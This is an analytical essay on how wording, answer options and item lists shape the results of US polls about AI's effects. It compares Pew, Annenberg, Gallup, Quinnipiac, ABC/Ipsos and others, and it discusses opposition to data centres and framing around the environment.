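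Labels can also suggest an answer. "Medical research and discoveries" invites people to think of successes, because a discovery is normally a good thing. Elon's item on healthcare systems and the quality of treatment had a net score of only +14 in 2023. The wording may explain part of the difference from Annenberg's +41, but so may the gap of more than two years between the surveys and the fact that one asked about research and the other about treatment. Still, people's relative optimism about medicine does not depend on one label. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, found that people consistently have the highest hopes for healthcare.

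Adding examples in brackets can also affect the answers. Blue Rose's list included "energy prices" twice, once alone and once with oil and gas prices as examples. The net score was −21 without the examples and −16 with them. The presentation does not specify whether respondents were randomly assigned one version, so the 5-point difference is only suggestive. The examples may have led people to think of petrol prices rather than the electricity that data centres use.

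Annenberg's hardest item to interpret is "U.S. competition with China". Only 5% expected a positive impact, 43% expected a negative one, and 30% were not sure. A positive impact could mean that AI helps the United States win or that it makes the rivalry less dangerous. Someone who thinks that rivalry spurs invention could even call fiercer competition positive. Annenberg's spring press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), describes the item as about "U.S.-China relations", which fits a less dangerous rivalry much better than an American win.

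The ambiguity probably isn't the only reason for the uncertainty. In June 2026 Pew asked a much clearer question, whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI, and 33% were still not sure. Another 36% answered China, 12% the US and 18% about equal (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026). With a better label, readers would know what the 43% meant, but respondents who didn't know enough to answer would still be unsure.

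### Jobs and inequality

Pew also asks about jobs, but it asks how AI will change their number rather than whether its impact will be positive or negative. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference, and 14% were not sure. In an Annenberg survey at almost the same time, 58% said the impact on employment and jobs would be negative.

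The two polls can both be right despite the 13-point difference, because they asked different questions. Pew's respondents only had to predict the number of jobs, while Annenberg's had to judge an overall impact. In the Annenberg poll, 23% answered "equal", which would fit someone who expects fewer but better jobs. Pew also asked about a period twice as long. The main finding is the same, since few respondents in either poll were optimistic.

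A question about the respondent's own job gives a much lower figure. In Annenberg's spring wave, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Many people therefore seem to expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs but not their own.

Inequality is missing from Annenberg's list, but other pollsters have asked about three different kinds of it. In Pew's June survey, 51% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, against 7% who thought it would narrow it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October 54% saw a "high risk" of greater economic inequality. *AI at Work* (2026), by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative working with Ipsos, reports that 51% of workers believed widespread AI at work would only or mostly benefit business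 owners and executives. These figures don't together show that half of Americans expect AI to increase inequality, because the first is about countries, the second about a risk and the third about who gains at work. Their similarity is largely a coincidence.

Elon's version had a different fault because it asked about AI's impact on "reducing wealth inequalities in society". Respondents who expected AI to widen the gap had to say that its impact on reducing inequality would be negative. In 2023, 37% gave a negative answer, 8% gave a positive one and 30% were not sure. Some of that 30% may have been unsure what the question meant. Pew's answer options, "increase", "decrease" and "not make much difference", avoid this problem.

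### The arts, relationships and human abilities

Annenberg found that 22% of respondents were positive about AI's effect on the creative arts and 43% were negative. Respondents could have been judging the quality of films and songs, the income of illustrators or the pleasure of making something themselves. Answers varied greatly by age, with a net score of −39 among adults under 30 and −6 among those aged 65 and over.

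People are more positive when they judge their own creativity. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that about one in five US adults said chatbots helped their creativity, while 11% said chatbots hurt it. The two results are compatible, since a person can use a chatbot to write a birthday poem and still expect professional writers to lose work. But a pollster who asked only one question about "culture" would get a positive or a negative result depending on which question she chose.

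Polls on human relationships show a similar pattern. In Elon's 2023 survey, 46% thought AI would affect people's relationships with others more negatively than positively, and 7% thought the opposite. When Pew asked in 2026 about chatbots' effect on respondents' own relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt. The surveys differ in date, technology and framing, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

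Elon University's *Poll* covers a later, more detailed survey on a narrower subject, AI's effect on 12 human capacities. In July 2025 it asked 1,005 adults about each capacity, and more respondents expected harm than good for all 12. The margin was 55% to 9% on social and emotional intelligence, 53% to 14% on willingness to think deeply, and 42% to 9% on identity and purpose in life. These results are more like one piece of evidence than twelve, because somebody who believes that AI makes people mentally lazy or lonely will answer most of the items the same way. When the same people judged AI's effect on "the essence of being human" as a whole, 41% expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 25% mostly for the worse and 9% mostly for the better.

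### Two meanings of "the environment"

Running AI takes electricity, water and land, but people can also use it to save energy or monitor pollution. A poll item on "environmental protection and sustainability" covers both effects, so respondents must decide which to think about.

Researchers have mostly studied the second. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reviews 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Most of the studies suggest positive effects, usually on a small scale and with little attention to wider consequences. The public mostly answers as though the item were about the first. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that by September 2025, Americans were nearly twice as likely to say that AI would hurt the environment as to say that it would help. They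 were also more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about the impact of meat production or air travel.

This may be a recent association. In Elon's 2023 list, an item with the same label as Annenberg's drew 22% positive, 23% negative and 29% not sure. Annenberg's 2026 figures are 15% positive, 48% negative and 15% not sure. The answer scales, time spans and neighbouring items differ, so the exact size of the change can't be known, but those differences alone can't explain a change this large.

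In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how far each meaning can move people's answers. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment on Prolific, an opt-in platform. After exclusions, they had 2,142 US participants in five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more in combination with other policies. Two others read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each message, one group's text named a scientific source and the other's named a news source. The fifth group read no text.

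Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 to +100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The paragraph on saving energy raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the paragraph on using energy lowered it by 29.4. This left the two sets of readers about 50 points apart, with one average clearly positive and the other clearly negative. The source of the text made almost no difference.

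Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about buildings, whereas the negative one was about AI technologies in general, so the negative text's larger effect does not prove that bad news is more persuasive. This difference may also explain why only the negative text spread to other opinions, lowering ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, as might be expected from a paragraph about energy in buildings.

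The effects would probably be smaller in an ordinary poll. Participants had to rate what the text said on the same −100 to +100 scale, so some may have repeated its message as their own view. Brodeur and colleagues also dropped the fastest participants and those who could not name the study's topics, who were presumably the least likely to have absorbed the text. And participants read a paragraph of figures, whereas a battery item is only a few words long. Still, the result shows that many people's opinions on AI and the environment depend heavily on which effect they have in mind. Participants who read any of the texts also rated themselves as less informed than those who read nothing, by 4 to 5 points on a scale of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people had not previously reconciled the two sides.

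The average of 8.5 should not be taken as a national figure. AP-NORC's poll, from the same year, came out strongly negative.

### Data centres "in your area"

People have much less to imagine when a question asks about building something nearby. Annenberg asked whether people would oppose or support new data centres in their area, and opposition rose from 49% in spring 2026 to 61% in summer. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 7 to 17 points. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise.

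The data centre question was worded the same way in spring and summer, but the list of effects respondents were asked about changed. The spring list included medical research, while the summer list included the environment, jobs and privacy, and was far gloomier on average. If respondents saw the list first, the new items could have worsened their mood or reminded them of pollution just before the data centre question.

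Annenberg does not state the order of the questions, but it labels the battery AI4, the regulation question AI5 and the data centre question AI7, which suggests that the battery came first. If so, a gloomier battery should have affected the regulation question too. The share saying that government had done too little rose by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. This is evidence against a general change of mood, though the battery could still have reminded respondents of the environment specifically. However, the spring list also contained a reminder, the item on household utility costs.

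Better evidence comes from pollsters who never used Annenberg's battery. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports four polls for Heatmap Pro with unchanged wording. Opposition was 42% in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and about 75% in August. The polling firm Public First asked about a data centre within 3 miles of people's homes, and Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 28% in January to 41% in July. The increase is real, although the new battery may have added a few points to Annenberg's figure. Only a split-ballot experiment, with the battery before the question in one version and after it in the other, could show whether it did.

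The polls show similar trends but different levels of opposition. In July, 41% opposed a data centre in Public First's poll, compared with 61% in Annenberg's. In early March, Gallup found 71% opposed, while Annenberg found 49%. Gallup's question named "AI data centers", and only about 2% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 30% of Annenberg's. Gallup had copied the wording from its question on nuclear power so it could compare the two fairly. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) reports that 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data centre.

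Environmental concern is only part of the opposition to data centres. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 59% would have higher energy or water prices on their mind, 50% environmental harm and 27% new jobs. The opposition also extends beyond people's own communities. In October about two-thirds of respondents told ABC News and its partners that they opposed new data centres in the country, and only somewhat more opposed them in their own community. A question about data centres "in your area" is also hypothetical for most opponents, since only 8% of them live near one, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026).

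Public First's head of research, Seb Wride, argues in ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* (2026) that opposition to data centres reflects growing concern about AI in general. Annenberg's results don't fit this well. Expectations of AI's impact on the country stayed level while opposition to data centres rose by 12 points. Heavy users of AI are much less negative than non-users about its impact on the country, but 60% of them oppose local data centres, compared with 64% of non-users. Wride could still be right that data centres give people a way to act on a concern they already had.

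Even for something as physical as a data centre, the choice of which effects to list can determine whether opinion looks favourable or unfavourable. In January 2026, Pew asked 8,512 adults whether data centres were mostly good or bad for five things. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% said bad and 4% good for the environment, and 38% and 6% for home energy costs. But 25% said good and 15% bad for local jobs, and 23% and 12% for local tax revenue. The jobs result is the opposite of the usual one for AI, because respondents are thinking of the people who build and run the data centres.

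These percentages are shares of all adults, including the 25% who had heard nothing about data centres and were not asked about their effects. The topline from Pew Research Center (2026) gives percentages of those who were asked, 53% of whom said data centres were bad for the environment. A reader could easily mistake the difference between 39% and 53% for a change of opinion.

### Where people don't know

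Uncertainty also varies between areas, and it affects the net score because people who take no side pull it towards zero. In Annenberg's battery, 90% of people who took a side on China were negative, as were 92% of those who took a side on privacy. But the net scores were −38 for China and −63 for privacy, because more people took no side on China.

Elected officials are unsure about similar effects. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 1,028 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 2023 about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. "I don't know" was most common on international conflicts (26%) and great power war (24%), followed by the US economy (22%), bias and discrimination (21%) and inequality (20%). However, the paper contradicts itself, because its methods section states that officials could not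 choose "I don't know" on the items about national and international effects. The ordering is still plausible and resembles the public's, with foreign affairs near the top.

The officials also answered differently about the economy and jobs. More of them expected AI to make the US economy grow (38%) than shrink (24%), but many more expected it to reduce jobs in their community (48%) than to add them (17%).

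A high share of unsure respondents is a reason for caution about a question's wording as well as its topic. Different questions about privacy, where few people are unsure, give similar results. Pew found in February 2026 that about 70% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% more secure, close to the 69% and 6% in Annenberg's battery. But on the environment, where Elon once found 29% unsure, one paragraph of text changed the results.

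### Building and reading a battery

A pollster can avoid most of these problems before the survey starts:

- Ask an open question first, in a separate survey, about which effects of AI people expect. Use the answers to choose the areas, instead of choosing those that make news or interest the sponsor.
- Give each item one effect and a clear direction. "The number of jobs in the US" is better than "employment and jobs", and "the gap between rich and poor" better than "reducing inequality".
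- Split "the environment" into the resources AI uses and the uses people make of AI.
- Put any question about AI's overall impact before the battery, so that the list cannot influence it, and randomise the order of the areas.
- Publish the order of the questions and the "not sure" share for every area.

Long lists tire people, and a tired respondent may give the same answer to every item. Hatz and colleagues dealt with this by showing each official a random selection from each block, such as three items out of six. But an item shown to only half the sample has a margin of error about 1.4 times as wide as one shown to everyone.

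If pollsters have to change the list between waves, the safest course is to give the old list to a random half of the sample. Annenberg could have measured directly whether its summer items affected answers to the data centre question if it had done this.

Readers should check the full list in the topline before relying on a summary. It helps to count how many items share a theme and to ask which obvious areas are missing. Comparing two areas in the same wave is usually safe if the gap is large. Following one area over time is also usually safe if its wording, answer scale and position stay the same. An average across areas depends mostly on which areas the poll lists, so it should not be the basis for a headline.

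## Offering a middle answer and a "not sure" answer

For each of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, between 16% and 28% of respondents answered "equal", and between 7% and 30% were not sure. If Annenberg had offered only positive and negative answers, many of these people would have picked one, but nobody knows which. Questions about AI's overall impact also differ in the answers they offer. Pew includes a middle answer, while Quinnipiac doesn't.

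### The classic experiments

In the 1970s the American sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a series of split-ballot experiments, collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, interviewers asked whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain. About 29% said easier, 45% said more difficult, and 22% volunteered that the law should stay as it was. When interviewers read out "stay as it is now" as a third option, 40% chose it, while "easier" fell to 23% and "more difficult" to 33%. Across the experiments, offering a middle answer usually raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 points.

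The balance between the two sides hardly changed. Among people who took a side, 61% wanted divorce to be more difficult in the first version and 59% in the second, and Schuman and Presser saw the same pattern in most of their experiments. If the pattern always held, a reader could compare polls with and without a middle answer by ignoring everyone who took no side. The negative share of side-takers is based on this idea. It is the number of negative answers divided by the total number of negative and positive answers.

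Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of adding a sentence or two inviting people to say they have no opinion. Without the invitation, 50% agreed that Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America, 35% disagreed and 15% said they didn't know. With it, about 38% gave no opinion, 39% agreed and 23% disagreed. The invitation therefore raised the share without an opinion by about 23 percentage points. Among those who took a side, agreement again changed little, from 59% to 63%.

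In *Experiments with the Middle Response Alternative in Survey Questions* (1987), George Bishop confirmed that many more people choose a middle answer when the question offers one. But he also found that these people would not necessarily split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose a side, so leaving out the middle answer can change which view seems more popular. Where the middle answer appeared in the list also affected how many people chose it. Pew always puts "equally concerned and excited" last, which keeps its results comparable over time, but a different order might have changed the 37% who chose it in 2026.

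These experiments used interviewers, so respondents could give an answer that wasn't on the list, whereas online respondents can only pick an option or skip the question. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warn that differences between their current online results and their old telephone results may come from the change in survey method.

### What a middle answer can mean

A person who answers "equal" may have weighed AI's benefits against its harms and found them about the same size. She may instead be ambivalent, with strong, unreconciled feelings on both sides, like a bookkeeper who finds a chatbot useful but has read a worrying article about AI. Or she may choose "equal" because it is an acceptable answer that lets her move on without thinking about the question.

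The last possibility is serious. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Sturgis, Smith and Caroline Roberts asked people who had chosen a "neither" answer what they meant by it. The large majority had no opinion and apparently preferred not to admit it.

On AI, though, several results suggest that most middle answers are more than an escape. In Annenberg's summer survey, 22% of people who had not used AI in the past month said its impact on the country would be equal, and 15% were not sure. Among heavy users, 37% said equal and only 5% were not sure. If "equal" were mainly a cover for ignorance, one would expect non-users to choose it more often. (They may also just be surer that AI is bad, since 54% of them gave a negative answer.)

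Annenberg's respondents also chose "equal" more often for the country as a whole than for any of the 13 areas. In summer, 35% chose it for the country and between 16% and 27% chose it for each of the six areas in that wave. A wish to avoid thinking doesn't easily explain this gap, because people can choose "equal" for that reason on every item. Someone who expects AI to help medicine and harm privacy, however, will take a side on each of those but may well call the overall impact equal.

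Bentley-Gallup (2025), an annual survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, found that 57% of Americans thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good. In the same survey, only 16% thought tariffs had an equal mix of positive and negative effects. A general habit of picking the middle answer can't explain this difference. However, tariffs divide people by party, which makes it easier to take a side, and another 9% were unsure about tariffs.

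None of this distinguishes people who think AI's gains and losses cancel out from people who expect both cures for cancer and mass unemployment. Gallup has not always been careful about this distinction. Gallup (2024) described the 56% who chose the middle answer that year as believing that AI has "a net neutral effect", which is an odd description of the second group.

The label on the middle answer probably matters too. YouGov (2025) asked an opt-in sample about AI's effects on society, and 16% chose "neither positive nor negative". Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, and 14% said "neither good nor bad". Middle answers with an "equal" label usually get between 30% and 60%. Taken literally, "neither" means that AI has no particular effect, so someone who expects both good and bad effects has to choose another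 answer. YouGov's figure rose to 28% when the question was about respondents' own lives, where "no particular effect" is much more plausible. But these polls also had different samples and dates from those with "equal" labels.

A pollster can also offer "both equally" and "neither" as separate answers. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which party people trusted to do a better job of handling AI, and 6% said both equally while 49% said neither. A single middle answer such as "no difference" would have merged the two groups, and readers could have mistaken widespread distrust of the parties for indifference between them.

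### Where the unsure go

If a question has no "not sure" option, some unsure people skip it and others answer anyway. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll shows how much an explicit option can matter. When interviewers asked about good and harm in people's daily lives, 11% gave no opinion. When they asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, they added "or don't you know enough about it to say?", and 46% said they didn't know enough. The second question is harder, so the added words don't explain the whole difference. Among people who said they knew "hardly anything" about AI, the share without an opinion rose from 17% on the first question to 69% on the second. Even among those who claimed to know "a great deal", 27% said they didn't know enough to answer the second.

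Two questions on jobs hint at which answer unsure people would choose if they weren't offered "not sure". Both asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference, but only Pew's included "not sure".

| Answer | Pew, June 2026 | Quinnipiac, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 71% | 70% |
| More jobs | 5% | 7% |
| Not much difference | 10% | 18% |
| Not sure or no answer | 15% | 5% |

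The shares on the two sides are nearly the same in both polls, which differ mainly in how many people answered "not sure" and how many answered "not much difference". Some of Quinnipiac's 18% may therefore be people who had no idea. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and Quinnipiac gave no time span, but it fits what Sturgis, Roberts and Smith found when they questioned people about their middle answers.

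Annenberg's question on local data centres may have the same problem. Annenberg recorded 0% as not sure in both waves, although 26% had been unsure about AI's effect on household utility costs, so respondents presumably saw no "not sure" option. If so, the 25% who answered "neither" in summer include both people who don't mind a data centre and people who have never thought about one.

### Five polls with and without a middle answer

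Roser compared five probability polls and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. This comparison is a good test of whether middle answers explain the disagreements. The table lists the questions and results.

| Poll (2026) | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes the respondent feel | More excited than concerned 9%, equally both 37%, more concerned than excited 52%, no answer 1% |
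| Gallup, May | "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" | More good than harm 9%, equal amounts 52%, more harm than good 39% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact of AI on the U.S. over the next 10 years | Very positive 8%, somewhat positive 10%, equal 35%, somewhat negative 18%, very negative 21%, not sure 8% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in "your day-to-day life" | More good 34%, more harm 55%, no opinion 11% |
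| ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Good 42% (extremely good 2%), bad 57% (extremely bad 17%) |

The Gallup figures come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). From these results one can calculate three summaries of each poll.

| Poll | Positive | Net score | Negative share of side-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 9% | −43 | 52 / 61 = 85% |
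| Gallup | 9% | −30 | 39 / 48 = 81% |
| Annenberg | 18% | −21 | 39 / 57 = 68% |
| Quinnipiac | 34% | −21 | 55 / 89 = 62% |
| ABC News and partners | 42% | −15 | 57 / 99 = 58% |

Roser points out that when a poll offers a middle answer, many people choose it and fewer report a positive view. In the three polls with a middle answer, 9% to 18% of respondents gave a positive answer, compared with 34% and 42% in the two polls without one. Negative answers differed less, at 39% to 52% with a middle answer and 55% and 57% without.

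The shares in the last column range from 58% to 85%. If middle answers drew from both sides at the same rate, as in the divorce experiment, all five would be roughly equal. Their margins of error are about 2 to 4 points, so the order of neighbouring polls is uncertain, but chance can't explain a range of 27 points. Either the middle answer draws far more people from the positive side than from the negative one, or the polls measure different things.

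Suppose that all five polls measured the same opinion and that ABC's result is what people say when they must choose a side. Gallup found 9% positive and 39% negative, while ABC found 42% and 57%. To produce that difference, 65% of the people who moved from Gallup's middle to a side (33 of 51 percentage points) would have to choose the positive one. For Annenberg's "equal" and "not sure" respondents, the figure is 57%. Both figures are believable. For Pew, it is 87% (33 of 38 points), so nearly everyone who feels equally concerned and excited would have to call AI good for society.

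There is a reason to expect some lean in this direction. ABC News's figures imply that about 40% of Americans think AI is good for society without calling it extremely good, and about 40% think it is bad without calling it extremely bad. The whole 15-point negative lead comes from people who chose an extreme answer. People with mild views are presumably the most willing to move to a middle answer, and almost everyone on the positive side has mild views, compared with about 70% of the negative side. But this explains only part of the lean. If half of the 52% who chose Gallup's middle answer came from each mild group, 16% would be left on the positive side and 31% on the negative side. Of the people still taking a side, 66% would then be negative, compared with 81% in Gallup's poll.

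The evidence better supports the other explanation, that the questions measure different things. Pew's February 2026 question about AI's impact on society got 16% positive and 40% negative answers. Among those who chose a side, 71% were negative, close to Annenberg's 68% for a very similar question and well below the 85% on Pew's question about concern and excitement. Pew offered a middle answer and drew on the same panel both times, so the middle answer can't explain the gap between its two results. The gap probably comes from what each question asks people to judge or feel.

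Polls without a middle answer also differ. When ABC and its partners asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally, 50% said good and 49% bad, a net score of +1. Quinnipiac's question about respondents' daily lives got 34% good and 55% bad, a net score of −21. Some of that gap may come from Quinnipiac using live interviewers or asking what AI *will* do instead of what it *is*.

The polls also differ on how much opinion has changed recently. Quinnipiac's net score fell from −6 in April 2025 to −21 in March 2026, and the share with no opinion dropped from 18% to 11%. Gallup's net score fell from −19 to −30 between May 2025 and May 2026, while Pew's fell only from −40 to −43 between June 2025 and June 2026. If all three questions measured the same opinion, Pew's score should have fallen more. Perhaps people who were already more concerned than excited in 2025 have since decided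 that AI does more harm than good, which would change their answer to Gallup but not to Pew.

Roser's title claims that Americans are more negative than positive "no matter how you ask", which is a little too strong. Just Capital (2026), an organisation that surveys the public on corporate behaviour, reports that in January 66% expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years rather than a net negative, up from 58% in the autumn. In Napolitan's December poll, voters were almost evenly split, at 41% good and 40% bad. Roser sensibly included only probability samples whose pollsters publish their full wording and results, and five such polls deserve more weight than these two. Still, Just Capital's figure is 24 points above the most positive of the five, perhaps partly because the question was asked differently.

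### Monmouth against Rethink Priorities

The sharpest conflict of this kind dates from early 2023, so it is now useful only as a test of wording. Monmouth University (2023) found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm to society, 46% expected equal amounts and 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put a similar question to an online sample and estimated that 48% expected more good, 19% an even balance and 31% more harm, with 2% giving no opinion. The net score (more good minus more harm) was −32 for Monmouth and +17 for Rethink. Among people who chose a side, 82% expected more harm in Monmouth's poll and 39% in Rethink's, so the two polls disagree about which side was ahead even when the middle answers are left out.

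The two polls differed in at least four ways. Rethink's scale had more gradations, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so instead of choosing the middle answer. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink suspects made people imagine something hostile. Monmouth telephoned 805 adults in January, while Rethink surveyed 2,444 people from the opt-in platform Prolific. ChatGPT was only two months old when Monmouth called, but by the time of Rethink's poll in late April, people had had time to try it and to read technology leaders' calls for a pause in AI research.

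The scale surely contributed, since the middle shrank by 27 points, but it can't be the only cause. If everyone who left Monmouth's middle, and the few who gave no answer, had moved to the positive side, "more good" would have reached only about 38%, but Rethink got 48%. "More harm" would have stayed at 41%, but Rethink got 31%, a drop larger than sampling error would easily produce. A five-step scale also doesn't guarantee a small middle, since Annenberg's was 35%.

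In May 2023, less than three weeks after Rethink's poll, Gallup asked a probability sample a question with three answers and no phrase about machines thinking for themselves. Gallup reports that 40% said more harm than good, almost exactly Monmouth's figure. If the date were the main cause, opinion would have had to become much more favourable by April and then much less favourable again within weeks. The result also counts against Monmouth's phrase as the main cause, though less decisively, because another difference between the Gallup and Monmouth polls could have cancelled its effect.

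That makes the sample a more likely explanation. People who do online studies for money are probably more comfortable with technology than the average adult. Rethink corrected for this as far as it could with multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education, income and party, then uses the known mix of those traits in the population to predict the national result. It can't adjust for a liking for technology that the traits in the model don't capture. Rethink also tried weights that included how often people use the internet, which barely changed the results, but people who are online equally often can feel very differently about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's Prolific sample was also more favourable than a national poll about AI's effect on the environment.

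But a sample of AI enthusiasts wouldn't easily explain every result. Rethink estimated that 70% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with 55% when Monmouth asked a very similar question. Enthusiasts might support such an agency, but it would be odd for them to support it more than everyone else.

The scale and the sample most likely explain most of the difference between the two polls, and the description explains some of it. Nobody can calculate each one's share, because there is only one difference and at least four possible causes. Rethink wrote that the cause was not immediately clear, but it could have partly investigated it by randomly splitting its 2,444 participants into four groups, one for each combination of Monmouth's scale or its own with Monmouth's description or its own. Each comparison would then have been between two sets of about 1,222 people. The margin of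 error on a difference would have been about 4 points before any loss from weighting, which is small enough to detect an effect of roughly the size needed to explain the gap. Measuring the effect of the sample would have required a second survey that put the same questions to a probability sample.

### Which options to offer and how to report them

A question about AI's overall impact should have a middle answer, because "about as much good as harm" is a reasonable view of AI and a pollster who omits it will record people as holding views they don't hold. Leaving it out makes more sense when people will face a choice between two options, such as a local ballot on a data centre. The middle answer should describe only one view. "Equal amounts of good and harm" and "little effect either way" are different opinions, and if the pollster expects many people to hold each, the question can offer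 both.

"Not sure" belongs on any question that a large part of the public has probably never considered, such as AI's effect on competition with China. Some people who do have a view will choose it because it is easier, so on a familiar subject the pollster may prefer to leave it off the screen and let people skip the question.

A follow-up question can give a pollster the benefits of both formats. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos asked about voting for Congress, they asked undecided people which party they leaned towards, which left only 1% of registered voters undecided. Pew could do the same with the 37% who feel equally concerned and excited, and still compare answers to its original question with those from earlier polls. The follow-up would also show whether 87% of these people lean positive, as they would have to if Pew's and ABC's questions measured the same thing. The leaners'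 answers might differ somewhat from those of people who had never seen a middle option, so a pollster should publish them separately.

However a pollster asks the question, the middle and "not sure" shares should appear next to the other results. A chart in Pew Research Center's August 2026 article leaves out people who felt equally concerned and excited, with a note below about the omission. A reader who sees only that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited could easily assume that the rest had no opinion. Adding the 37% in the middle to one side is worse. A newspaper could then truthfully report that 89% of Americans are at least as concerned as excited about AI, or that 46% are at least as excited as concerned.

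A net score also needs to be reported with the percentages behind it. Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's net scores are both −21, but 18% of respondents are positive in one poll and 34% in the other. The net scores alone don't show this difference in how many Americans welcome AI.

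## Wording the answers: good or harm, concerned or excited, agree or disagree

In spring 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked Americans whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey from June, in which 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. The net scores are +1 for Ipsos and −40 for Pew. Pew offered a middle answer, which 38% chose, but the answer wording in the two polls also measured different things.

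### Feelings, forecasts and verdicts

"Concerned" and "excited" are feelings, "a positive impact over the next 10 years" is a forecast, and "more benefits than drawbacks" is a judgment about the present. One person can sensibly give a different answer to each, though news stories tend to treat them all as attitudes to AI. For example, a bookkeeper who uses a chatbot to draft her letters would agree with Ipsos's statement that today's products do more good than bad. Over ten years she expects better medicine and fewer bookkeepers, so she would tell Annenberg that the impact will be equally positive and negative. She would also tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited, because she might lose her job. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so people worry about house fires they don't expect to have.

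Pew's 2025 survey shows that many people are willing to use AI's help even though they are more concerned than excited about it. Kennedy and colleagues found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited, and 73% would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks (only 13% would let it assist them a lot). Since 50% and 73% add up to 123%, at least 23% of adults must have been in both groups. Concern also doesn't always mean opposition to AI, because some people worry that it will be used too little. In the same survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, while 21% were extremely or very concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use it.

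In each of three polls from 2025, the same people answered more than one kind of question. For the third, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 US citizens from its opt-in panel in March.

| Poll | What the question measured | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Verdict on today's products and services | 42% | 41% | +1 |
| Ipsos | Feeling: "excited" and "nervous", in separate statements | 38% | 64% | −26 |
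| YouGov | Forecast for one's own life | 26% | 28% | −2 |
| YouGov | Forecast for society | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| YouGov | Feeling: "excited" and "concerned", ticked on a list | 19% | 47% | −28 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Rating AI's benefits or risks to society as high | 25% | 57% | −32 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Feeling: more excited or more concerned | 10% | 50% | −40 |

Within each poll, the question about feelings gave the most negative result, so differences between samples can't explain the pattern.

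Part of the reason may be that the emotional words differ in strength. "Excited" is a strong word, while "concerned" is mild enough that a person can choose it without being alarmed. YouGov's list also included "hopeful", which 24% ticked, and "scared", which 22% ticked. Comparing those two words would suggest a tie, while comparing "excited" with "concerned" in the same set of answers would give the negative side a 28-point lead.

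Experiments on other subjects confirm that a word's emotional charge can affect answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2005 survey in which 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Nobody seems to have run a similar test on "concerned" and "excited" in Pew's AI question, for example by replacing "excited" with "hopeful" for half the sample.

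### Why Ipsos and Pew disagreed

Ipsos asked people to judge AI products and services by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, while Pew asked them to weigh concern against excitement about the increased use of AI in daily life.

The best evidence is for the effect of asking about emotions, and it comes from Ipsos's own survey. The statements on excitement and nervousness also began with "products and services using artificial intelligence" and used the same agree/disagree format. Changing only from a judgment to feelings lowered the net score from +1 to −26, which is 27 of the 41 points between Ipsos and Pew. The comparison is imperfect because people who agree that AI makes them both nervous and excited count on both sides.

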